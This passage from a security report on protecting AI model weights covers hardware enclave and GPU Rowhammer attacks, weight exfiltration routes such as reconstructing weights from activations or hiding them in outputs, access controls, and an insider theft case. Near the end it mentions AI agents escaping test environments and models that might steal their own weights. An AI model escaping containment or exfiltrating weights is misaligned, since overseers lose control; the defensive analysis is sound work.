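At Meta's later rate, the delivery of 10,000 accelerators would include about ten faulty ones. The acceptance sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including any of them, so the operator has to screen every accelerator. The usual method is to run calculations with known answers. Some defects appear only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain numbers, so a short test can easily miss them. Meta runs long tests when servers are already out of use for maintenance and very short ones alongside normal work. It found that each method catches some faults the other misses.

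Software can also check calculations as they happen. Most of the work in an AI model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices, for which there is a convenient shortcut. Take this small example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of the result add up to 62 and 72. The program can get the same totals without the full multiplication, by adding up the columns of A to get 4 and 6 and multiplying that single row by B:

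4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72

If a faulty chip returned 51 rather than 50, the second column would add up to 73 instead of 72, and the program would detect the error. For matrices with thousands of rows, the check takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for the multiplication. However, AI calculations round numbers heavily, so the program has to tolerate small differences and can miss small errors.

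When a check fails, the operator can repeat the calculation on other accelerators. If only one accelerator gives a different answer, it is probably faulty. The operator should remove it and resume training from a checkpoint that predates the error. Sabotage can also cause a wrong answer, so before sending the chip back for repair, the operator should save its attestation reports and compare the server's settings with the baseline.

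### Getting rid of the server

Server 214 may leave service after about five years, but some of its parts will leave much earlier. If the 1,250 servers contain 10,000 drives and 1% fail each year, the operator will have 100 failed drives a year, and a warranty often requires the customer to return them. A drive that no longer works in a server may still be readable in a laboratory, and a single drive could hold the 500 GB compressed version of Larch. Operators can usually pay to keep their failed drives, and they should do so for any that have held weights.

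Overwriting is an unreliable way to erase a solid-state drive, because the drive keeps spare areas that the operating system can't reach. Destroying the encryption key, as with expired checkpoints in backups, takes seconds and works even on a failed drive, if the operator encrypted the drive from the first day. For the most sensitive weights, the operator should also shred the drive, in case someone kept a copy of the key. The shredder should be made for solid-state drives, because one made for magnetic disks can leave a whole memory chip intact. The NSA's standard for solid-state drives calls for pieces no larger than two millimeters.

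Drives are the most obvious risk, but management controllers, network cards and switches also store passwords, certificates and network addresses in their own small memory chips. Accelerators are less of a problem because their main memory loses its contents without power. An operator can reasonably sell them after restoring the factory firmware and settings. It should also delete their identities from its list of approved devices, since their certificates remain genuine after the sale.

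Poor records can make these checks ineffective. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage business $35 million for the way it disposed of old equipment. The firm had hired a moving company to handle thousands of drives and servers, even though the company had no experience of destroying data. The moving company sold many of the devices, and some turned up on an internet auction site with customers' data still readable. Morgan Stanley never recovered most of them.

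A useful disposal record starts when staff take the drive out of the server. It gives the serial number, the catalogue entries for any model copies on the drive, the destruction method, the date and the names of two witnesses. The operator then compares the serial numbers of drives removed with those of drives destroyed. If staff removed 100 drives and the shredding company's certificate lists 99, someone has to find the missing drive before the operator closes its entries in the catalogue.

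The supply chain controls that Thiergart and colleagues propose do not cover disposal, although their draft assumes that operators will also follow most of the controls in existing high-security standards. NIST's SP 800-53 already has a control for disposing of components. An operator that follows only the draft could protect a server for five years and then have no rule for disposing of its drives.

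## How far can hardware checks be trusted, and what do they cost?

Confidential computing and attestation depend on secrets that a chip should keep even from the people who run the server. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted some of those secrets, in one case with less than $1,000 of equipment. The protections can also slow a server down, by about 1% to almost 40% in published tests.

### Cheap devices on the memory connection

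Engineers call the encrypted, isolated memory of a protected virtual machine an enclave, or a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's version for virtual machines is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP, while Intel's older SGX protects single programs. Memory modules plug into the main board, so the encrypted data travels over connections that someone who opens the server can reach. In 2025 one research team published two attacks on those connections, WireTap and TEE.fail, and another team published a third, Battering RAM. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

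| Attack | Memory and equipment | What it defeated | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; a device that only listens | Secrecy of SGX, including attestation keys | Intel: outside what the product protects against |
| Battering RAM | DDR4; a device costing under €50 | Memory protection in SGX and AMD's SEV | Intel: same, but an integrity mode on newer processors helps |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; under $1,000 of mostly secondhand equipment | Secrecy of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, including Intel attestation keys | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

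*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same weakness. When a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical, so an attacker can learn to recognize particular values without breaking the encryption. Intel's enclaves for consumer PCs avoided this by varying the result on every write. But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel moved to the simpler method for servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so affected servers will stay vulnerable until operators replace them.

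Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The new figure is within the $1,000 budget that defines an amateur in RAND's classification, though the attacker also needs some skill and access to the server. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel and takes three minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, warns that maintenance staff or government surveillance could provide access to the main board, and that the attack leaves no trace.

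Chip makers say they never promised to stop these attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not issue a CVE (an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities) for WireTap or Battering RAM, because it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. The integrity mode that helps against Battering RAM is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both as affected by the TEE.fail attack, so buying newer servers does not solve the problem.

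### A genuine accelerator report from the wrong computer

TEE.fail also undermined attestation for accelerators without tampering with one. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel uses to vouch for a fully updated server, which let them sign false reports that software was running in a protected virtual machine. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads with no protection while passing the checks.

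NVIDIA's signature on the accelerator's report was genuine, but the report doesn't show which machine the accelerator is in. The verifier normally relies on the protected virtual machine to establish that, and the researchers had forged the evidence that the virtual machine existed.

If Larch's developer releases the decryption key for the weights to any server with valid reports from Intel and NVIDIA, an attacker could bypass the data center's guards. The attacker could buy one genuine server, extract that server's own key at home, and receive the weights on an unprotected machine.

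The developer can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of those it knows are in guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues suggest such a list, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization formally endorse its machines. Intel says platform owners can use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. An operator with good hardware records could compile the list fairly easily, since 1,250 servers with two processors each have only 2,500 identities. The list fails if someone extracts a key from a listed processor, so the operator still has to supervise everyone who opens a server.

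Guards also can't stop an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed used to derive the chip's attestation key. As on NVIDIA's H100, anyone with the built-in secret can derive the key for any firmware version, so a processor with flawed firmware can pass as fully updated. An operator that still has Milan servers should keep valuable weights off them, or at least not rely on their attestation.

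### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An ordinary program can carry out a Rowhammer attack by reading the same rows of memory very rapidly, without physical access or administrator rights. *GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated the attack on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Osborne reports that one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

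NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stores extra bits with each small block of data so the memory can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can cause ECC to change the block to a wrong value without raising an error.

Later attacks took over whole machines. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, altered the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can reach. Their program could then read other users' data on the card, including cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. It then took full control of the host server, even with the IOMMU enabled. ECC would have stopped the attack, but the researchers found two cloud companies that rented out cards with ECC off by default. Turning it on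 can slow a card by up to 10% and use about 6% of its memory. Google paid the team a $600 reward, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then defeated ECC as well. The flip counts below are for the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Bit flips per GB | What the attacker could do | Protection that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruin a model's accuracy | ECC |
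| GeForge | 18 | Take over the host | ECC or IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Read other users' data; take over the host | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Take over the host | ECC or IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crash the card; take over the host | Neither fully |

With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one error an hour that the A6000 could detect but not repair. Each error stopped every job on the card until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud server under constant attack would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. They also took over the host with ECC on. Preparation took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

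The IOMMU still made a takeover much harder. With it off, 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for a takeover. With it on, a takeover required one of the rare errors that ECC repairs to a wrong value, and the team found only one such error on that card.

The GPUThor researchers demonstrated the takeover with ECC on for only one of the four cards in their study, the A6000. They rented the other three from a cloud company that didn't let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) overstates the result by reporting that the takeover works with ECC on for all four.

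Developers train the largest models on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not on any of the four cards. GPUThor caused no flips on the one HBM card the team tested, an A30, but the team did not test an H100 or a B200. NVIDIA's server accelerators since the A100 can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which reduces outages. But they use a similar kind of ECC, so three flips in one block could still produce a wrong value. HBM accelerators seem safer on this evidence, but nobody has shown that they are immune.

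In August 2026, NVIDIA advised using ECC and IOMMU isolation together and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, according to OSG's (2026) summary for American research computing centers. A driver update alone is not enough. Monitoring can miss errors because the card's counter of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and wrongly repaired blocks may not appear at all. A safer policy is never to put valuable weights on a GDDR6 card that also runs strangers' programs.

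### Gaps that remain when every chip is genuine

Attestation reports normally describe a machine at startup. If an intruder exploits a bug in the serving software an hour later, the digests of the firmware and startup software stay the same. Repeating the attestation every hour would probably not reveal GPUBreach either, since it changes page tables, not firmware. The operator therefore needs other ways to monitor what a machine does after it passes attestation.

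Thiergart and colleagues objected to Blackwell because its isolation depends on the host processor's enclave. TEE.fail makes that objection much more pressing. Thiergart and colleagues also note that the makers' threat models exclude physical attacks, whereas the attacker in SL5's threat model may well have someone inside the building.

Customers who share a server also depend on the host to route data correctly between accelerators. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a server with eight B300 accelerators, a type of Blackwell chip. NVSwitch chips connect the accelerators, which the host can divide into isolated groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. A host program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches before each customer's virtual machine starts. The customer can attest the virtual machine and the accelerators, but not Fabric Manager or the routing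 tables that direct data between accelerators. Link encryption should limit what a misrouted copy of the data reveals, but the customer still has to trust the host's setup. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can attest.

Operations that are harmless individually can also leak data when combined. To serve Larch, a program must read the weights, calculate with them and send text to users. A malicious program could use the same three permissions to hide a few bytes of the weights in each reply. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware attests the sequence of tasks. Another is to allow only large blocks of code that someone has already checked,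 both individually and together. An operator could adopt the second approach without help from a chip maker, but it would make the software harder to write and change.

### Why arithmetic is cheap and movement is expensive

Confidential mode barely slows calculations. In Yin and Wang's test, a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The mode mainly slows transfers between the protected virtual machine and the accelerator, because software has to encrypt the data and pass it through a bounce buffer. In the simplest arrangement, the transfer rate fell from 55 to 11 GB per second.

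At those rates, loading a 182 GB share of Larch's weights onto one accelerator takes about 16 seconds instead of 3, if the storage is fast enough. The weights then stay on the accelerator, and a user's question is only a few kilobytes, so the server can work for hours without another large transfer. A server that keeps moving data in and out is delayed every time.

Small instructions also add up. Each time the processor tells the accelerator to start a piece of work, it sends a command over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured the time per command on a B200 at 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. One of their serving tests needed about 185 commands for each step, and a step produced one token for each user:

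185 commands × about 12.3 extra microseconds ≈ 2.3 extra milliseconds

A step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. The extra time is roughly fixed, so it matters less when each step serves more users. Software can also reduce the slowdown by recording a series of commands and sending them as one. In an artificial test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

When several accelerators share a model, they have to exchange results over NVLink. Encryption slowed those exchanges by about 10% to 18% on B200s. Training relies heavily on these exchanges, and better software can't remove the slowdown.

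*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study that compared enclaves on CPUs with enclaves on Hopper H100 GPUs. The table shows its results beside the newer ones.

| Test | Hardware and model | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Serving answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Serving answers of 256 tokens | 14% less output |
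| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B | Serving with standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Serving with modified software | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 41-billion-parameter model | Training | Each step 13% longer |
| Yin and Wang | B300, GPT-OSS-120B | Serving at a fixed, low request rate | 1% less output |
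| Yin and Wang | B300, Qwen3.6-27B | Serving under heavy load | 13–26% less output |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Qwen2.5-3B | Restoring saved conversations | 131% longer wait for the first token |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Serving | 4–8% less output |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors without a GPU, Llama 2 | Serving | Under 10% less output, up to 20% more delay |

### Reconciling 1% with 39%

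Software explains most of the range in performance loss. Serving programs normally prepare the next step while they collect the results of the last one. Confidential mode makes the program wait for each transfer to finish, so the accelerator sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread, and on one accelerator the loss dropped from more than a third to around 1%, though they measured the two figures on different models. Yin and Wang recovered up to 92% of the loss on a busy B300 with a similar change of about 30 lines, but they had to return the machine before they could repeat the test.

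The measured slowdown from confidential mode also depends on the baseline. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, an unprotected B300 produced 4,522 tokens per second, which fell to 3,550 in confidential mode. Turning off the overlap between steps raised the protected figure to 4,104. That is about 9% below the original 4,522, but only 1% below the 4,153 that an unprotected server produced with the same setting. The 9% figure is the one to use when deciding whether to turn on confidential mode, because an operator that didn't need protection would leave the overlap on.

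The percentage loss is larger on faster chips because they speed up the arithmetic but not the transfers. The same kind of workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on a much faster B300. The modest losses that Chrapek and colleagues found on an H100 are therefore a poor guide to losses on Blackwell chips.

Small differences between the studies mean little. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main tests five times, but most of their other results come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. One early run on a machine they had not restarted showed a 16% loss for a workload that actually loses 2%. Yin and Wang's main figures also come from single runs. Both pairs work for companies with an interest in confidential computing (Confidential.ai and Phala), although they published some very unflattering results. Operators should test their own models with their own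 software before they budget for these losses.

Restart times are worth testing separately. In confidential mode, GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load onto a B300 with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with one that Yin and Wang designed to work around the slow connection. An operator still using the standard loader would notice the delay most during an outage, when many servers have to restart at once.

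Neither Blackwell study measured traffic between servers, where confidential mode could cause the largest slowdown. The mode stops network cards from reading an accelerator's memory directly, as they usually do, so data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. A large training run sends huge amounts of data between servers and might lose far more than the 13% measured inside one. Engineers also lose some of their best tools for finding slow code, because the mode disables detailed timing on the accelerator. It does not increase power consumption, and it takes up a small, fixed amount of memory (700 MB on a B200).

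### Should an operator pay for this in its own building?

An AI developer with its own data center controls the doors, the servers and the staff, so it has no outside landlord to guard against. It still has to pay for guards, because chip makers exclude physical attacks from what confidential computing protects against. If 10,000 accelerators cost $3 an hour each, losing 3% of their output to confidential computing would cost about $8 million a year, and losing 12% would cost about $32 million. That money could pay for much stricter control of administrators' accounts. Confidential computing also does little about researchers who are allowed to run their own code on the weights, since the hardware treats their programs as legitimate.

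The main weakness of guarding a building is that a remote intruder can still get into a server's operating system, for example with a stolen administrator's password. Confidential computing is designed for this case and keeps the weights unreadable even to an intruder who controls the host. Its own main weakness is that someone could attach a device to the memory, which guards can stop. An operator with its own building can use both protections.

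A customer who rents servers from an operator it doesn't trust is in a worse position, since the operator could install an interposer itself. Chuang and colleagues found several real services that used enclaves to avoid trusting whoever ran the machines, even though server enclaves depend on that operator for physical security. The protection is therefore probably most reliable for an operator that guards its own machines, although it is most often sold to customers who can't guard the machines they use.

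For such an operator, the case for confidential mode is stronger for serving than for training. Servers that answer users are more exposed to the internet, and with well-tuned software and fairly long answers, confidential mode often slows them by less than 5%. It slows training by more than 10% even within one server, and the slowdown across a large cluster is unknown. An operator can often isolate a training cluster from outside networks instead. It makes sense to turn on confidential mode first for serving the most valuable models, and to test it across several servers before using it on a training cluster.

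## Who may reach the weights, and who must approve it?

Confidential computing does not stop authorized users from running harmful code on the weights, so the operator has to decide who may start which programs and make the machines enforce that decision.

### Four kinds of access

A person with "access to Larch" might have any of four kinds of access. Someone who can read the weight files can copy them. Someone who can run code on the same machine as the weights can usually copy them too, because the code can open the same files and memory as the model's own software. Someone who can only query the model can send it text and get text back, which is enough for a distillation attack but not for copying the files. Someone who can touch the machine can pull out a drive or attach a device to the memory.

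Few tasks require all four. The table shows the least access that each task normally needs. A "job" is a program that runs under its own account, with no person logged in.

| Task | Reading the weight files | Running code beside the weights | Querying the model | Touching the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The training job | Training engineers, through reviewed code | Staff who evaluate checkpoints | Nobody |
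| Fine-tuning | The fine-tuning job | Engineers who maintain the fine-tuning software; customers supply only data | The customer or team that ordered the new version | Nobody |
| Interpretability research | The experiment's job | Researchers, through reviewed code | Researchers | Nobody |
| Serving | The serving job, when it starts | Serving engineers, through tested releases | Users, through the gateway | Nobody |
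| Repair | Nobody | Nobody; diagnostic programs run after the weights are gone | Nobody | Technicians, in pairs |

The column for reading weight files lists no people. Software has to read the files, but the people who start it mostly don't need to. RAND similarly says that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so an operator can put them behind an interface that resists copying. Before a repair, the operator can stop the job, withdraw the decryption key and clear the memory, so that the technician opens a server with no readable weights in it.

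### Logins, narrow permissions and expiry dates

These rules don't stop an intruder who can log in as someone with access. In a phishing attack, an employee types a password and a one-time code into a fake login page, and the attacker enters both on the real page seconds later. A hardware security key prevents this. The real site sends a random number, and the key signs it together with the address of the site in the browser. A fake site has a different address, so it gets nothing that the real site will accept.

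In 2022, attackers sent fake login pages to employees of the technology companies Twilio and Cloudflare. Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because Cloudflare required security keys. At Twilio, the attackers gained access to customers' data.

A security key does not help if malware on the employee's laptop takes over the session after login, or if an attacker persuades the help desk to register a new key. The operator should ask for the key again before each sensitive action and require two members of staff to replace a lost key.

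Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions that its current task needs. This is hard to maintain because people keep their old permissions when they change teams, and nobody complains about having too many. Expiry dates solve most of the problem. Suppose 200 researchers each need to run code beside Larch's weights for two weeks a year. With permanent permissions, an attacker can use any of the 200 accounts on any day, but if permissions expire after two weeks, only about eight accounts are useful at a time. A permission may run out in the middle of a long experiment, so it is better to let running jobs finish and block only new ones.

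### Two approvals for one action

Two-party authorization means the system blocks an action until two authorized people approve it. It suits rare and serious actions, such as exporting a copy of the weights, releasing a decryption key or approving new software to run beside the model. Changes to the list of approvers need it too, since otherwise one administrator could add a fake second approver.

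Thiergart and colleagues allow two ways of enforcing the rule. One is to split the key. Suppose the decryption key is the number 7 (a real one would have nearly 80 digits). A program picks a random multiplier, say 3, and gives each of three people a share, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

share 1 = 7 + 3×1 = 10
share 2 = 7 + 3×2 = 13, remainder 2
share 3 = 7 + 3×3 = 16, remainder 5

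Any two of the three people can recover the key, even if the third is away. The holders of shares 1 and 2, for example, compute 2×10 − 2 = 18 and divide by 11, and the remainder, 7, is the key. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key, some multiplier would have produced the same share.

The other way is an approval workflow, in which software holds a request until two people approve it. A workflow can show the approvers exactly what will happen, while a split key only controls whether the weights become readable. But the workflow software's administrator may be able to forge an approval. A split key does not depend on that administrator, though the machine that combines the shares then holds the whole key and could keep a copy.

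In a sensible design, each of two approvers signs the access request with a personal security key, and the tamper-resistant device that stores the decryption key checks both signatures itself. Nobody sees the decryption key, and the workflow's administrator cannot use it alone.

Requiring two people to approve an export can greatly reduce the risk from insiders. Suppose 20 people have the authority to approve exports, and each has a 1% chance of secretly working for an attacker. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%, but the chance that at least two do is 1.7%. These figures assume that the attacker recruits each person independently, but friends may collude, and malware on a shared system could capture both approvers' sessions. Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty, which makes it harder for a dishonest approver to choose a partner.

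### Approved programs only

A software allowlist blocks every program except those the operator has approved, usually by checking a signature or digest before the program starts. This protects against unknown malicious software, which a list of forbidden programs would miss. It can fail if an approved program runs any instructions a user gives it. Approving Python, for example, in effect approves every Python script. The allowlist must therefore cover scripts and software libraries as well as programs, or leave out general-purpose tools.

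Such a list is much easier to keep for a serving cluster than for a training cluster. Serving software does the same thing all day and might change once a week. If two reviewers each spent a full day on every release, review would take 16 hours a week. Training code can change every hour as engineers fix faults and try ideas. With 24 changes a day, and two reviewers each spending half an hour on every change, review would take 120 hours over a five-day week, which is full-time work for three people.

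An operator can reduce the work of reviewing code changes by separating out the parts of the training software most useful to a thief. The code that loads weights, saves checkpoints and opens network connections changes rarely, so two people can review every change to it. Settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights, can be supplied as numbers rather than code, and software can check that they fall within a normal range.

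That leaves the experimental code for the model's own calculations, which changes often and has to run with the weights. A busy team will probably tolerate no more than automatic tests and one human reviewer, so the operator should compensate by giving that code no network connection and limiting how much data can leave the cluster.

### One research request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that Larch behaves differently when it recognizes a test. To investigate, they need its activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Larch produces 16,384 of them per token at each layer.

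1. **Request.** The researcher asks for the activations at layer 60 for the last token of 2,000 prompts. The request states the purpose, the size of the output (about 66 MB) and an end date five days away.
2. **Approvals.** The head of research confirms that a smaller model would not answer the question. A weight custodian from another team checks what would leave the protected cluster. Both sign the same request.
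3. **Signed code.** The researcher writes the program and tests it on a small public model. A reviewer reads it, and the build system signs that exact version and adds it to the allowlist for this request.
4. **Run.** The researcher starts the job but never logs in to the machine. The job can use Larch's weights and write to one holding area, and it has no network connection.
5. **Output check.** Software confirms that the file contains 2,000 rows of 16,384 numbers from layer 60, rounds them slightly, and releases the file to the researcher.
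6. **Expiry.** After five days the permission and the allowlist entry lapse. The log keeps the request, both approvals and the digests of the program and its output.

The output check matters because activations can reveal weights. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of inputs x by a grid of weights W to get a list of outputs y:

y = Wx

One token gives one pair of x and y. Someone who collects 16,384 sufficiently different pairs can put the inputs in a grid X and the outputs in a grid Y, and then solve for the weights:

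W = YX⁻¹

If W has 16,384 rows and columns, this would reveal about 268 million weights, apart from small rounding errors. The researcher in the example gets activations from only one place in the model and for only 2,000 tokens, so the method fails. But one colleague could ask for the inputs and another for the outputs. The checking software therefore has to examine each file and also add up what everyone has received.

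A dishonest program could also hide stolen weights in the last digits of the activations. If it used two of every 16 bits, it could take about 8 MB per request and would need about 60,000 requests to remove the 500 GB version of Larch. Rounding the activations destroys most of the hidden data, and the unusual number of requests would attract attention well before all the weights were taken.

This process might take a day or two at first, mostly spent waiting for people. A repeat with new prompts could take minutes if the approvals cover it, because the program has not changed. This is still a serious slowdown for a researcher who used to get the same numbers in 30 seconds. The operator can reduce it by offering a ready-made, approved program for common requests.

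### Emergency access

If the service fails at night, an engineer may not be able to wait for a second approver. In its discussion of two-party authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST tells organizations to consider this risk where safety requires an immediate response.

For emergencies, the usual solution is an account that one person can open alone. Opening it sets off an alarm, the system records every command, and access ends automatically after, say, two hours. Someone who did not take part reviews the record the next working day. An intruder may cause an outage to get someone to open the account, so it should have limited permissions and never allow reading or exporting weights. In most emergencies, engineers need to restart servers or go back to the previous signed version, and neither task requires those permissions.

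The operator should count how often staff use the account. If they open it every week, the normal process is too slow, and they have come to rely on an account meant for exceptions.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google software engineer Linwei Ding took confidential material that he had permission to see. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), trial evidence showed that he stole more than 2,000 pages about the computers Google uses to train and serve AI models. The pages covered Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and its custom smart network card. The trade secrets the department describes are designs and software, not model weights.

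The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024) summarizes how prosecutors say Ding took Google's files. He copied text from them into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal cloud account. This evaded Google's software for detecting sensitive data leaving the company. The uploads ran from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. The first indictment covered more than 500 files, and the Justice Department later raised the figure to more than 1,000.

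Ding was in China for almost five months of that period, meeting investors in a startup that had offered him a senior job. He was there again in December 2023, when a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he were at work.

According to the indictment, Google discovered these uploads around the end of December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented his own startup at a conference in Beijing. That was about 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last. He had already downloaded the files to his own computer.

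Google had controls on access and outgoing data, but evidently nothing that reliably stopped an authorized reader from copying text into a new file and sending it to a personal account. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have prevented this. Google could also have shown the most sensitive documents only in a remote session that disables copying, although Ding could still have photographed the screen. Totaling each employee's uploads over several months might have exposed the pattern.

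Two-party authorization would have done little to stop Ding, since engineers can't ask for a second approval every time they read a document. It would work better for weights, which nobody can paste into a notes application. Comparing badge records with the location of his laptop might have revealed the false attendance, but only after the uploads had ended.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that in August the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but overturned those for espionage, because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one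 year less a day. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Even if that is true, Google's controls failed, because they left that choice to him.

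### Rules for people in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding beside the weights, whether for training, serving, fine-tuning or interpretability research. They would also require two people to approve an operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian with the highest level of vetting.

The physical rules require two authorized people to be present at all times in the protected rooms. Custodians may enter without an escort, but everyone else, including suppliers' technicians and staff one level below, must be accompanied by a custodian and have their actions logged. Entrances have two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping through, partly to prevent employees from sharing credentials as Ding and his colleague did. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

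Keeping two custodians present during repairs requires a lot of people. If repairs in one room went on around the clock, this would take 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for vacations and illness. Technicians often work for a hosting company rather than the model owner, and there is a dispute over whether Anthropic's security program covers such staff well enough.

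The draft sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, depending on access to the most sensitive models and to critical equipment.

| Level | Background checks | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Detailed disclosure form; new checks every 18 months at level 1 | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgment of monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
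| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also giving notice of travel, and accepting two-party authorization |
| 5 (weight custodians) | The same interviews; new checks every 13 months | Also special custodian procedures, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Monitoring also increases with the level, from occasional criminal record checks and account audits to close tracking of what custodians do in restricted systems. If warning signs appear, the company can suspend an employee's access while it investigates.

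### Speed, privacy and the limits of private vetting

Researchers will object that these rules make it slow to test ideas. Thiergart and colleagues address this by dividing the network so that only work that needs direct access to the weights has to happen in an enclave. Elsewhere on the protected network, people and AI models can run unreviewed code in confined environments. This works well for research that can use smaller models, but poorly for research on behavior that appears only in the largest ones. Some of that research is about safety, so slowing it down also harms security.

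The draft calls for companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to adopt every rule now. One of the main situations it is meant for is a company close to automating AI research, when a delay would do the most harm. Unless an operator tries the rules on one team beforehand, it will find out too late whether its researchers can work under them.

Privacy is harder to deal with. NIST says in the draft that conflicts with coworkers and other signs of discontent often precede some kinds of insider crime, which is a reason to look at personnel records. It also acknowledges that this could raise serious privacy concerns and says lawyers should be involved. Thiergart and colleagues list the privacy laws of California and Illinois and the screening of people who are not US citizens among their open questions. Rules on foreign contacts and travel would most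 burden employees with family abroad, and AI research has many of them.

An operator can avoid some of this by monitoring the protected systems instead of people's lives. A record that someone read 2 TB at midnight is more useful, and much less intrusive, than a record that someone had an argument at lunch.

The most serious objection is that private vetting may not find a professional spy. The disclosure form imitates the US government's form for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. It also can't request a clearance for an employee on its own because, according to RAND, a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for official duties.

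Even a fairly good check can miss spies and flag many innocent people. Suppose a company screens 1,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and the check catches half of the spies while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 20 innocent people, and miss the other spy.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that companies may need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would include personnel security. Government vetting has also missed spies, so it would reduce the problem without removing it. Two-party authorization and restricted interfaces are a better answer because they still work when vetting fails. The remaining spy in the example would need an accomplice to export the weights. Vetting may help most by making that accomplice harder to find.

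### AI agents as users

Many accounts on an AI company's network now belong to software that acts on its own. In 2026, some AI agents escaped the test environments meant to contain them. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet offer measures specifically for models that might sabotage research or steal their own weights, but they expect many of the defenses against states to help.

The simplest mistake is to let an agent use an engineer's login. The agent then has all of the engineer's permissions, and the logs can't show which of them took an action. RAND recommends giving each application its own credentials with only the privileges it needs, and restricting which internal services and network resources a language model can reach.

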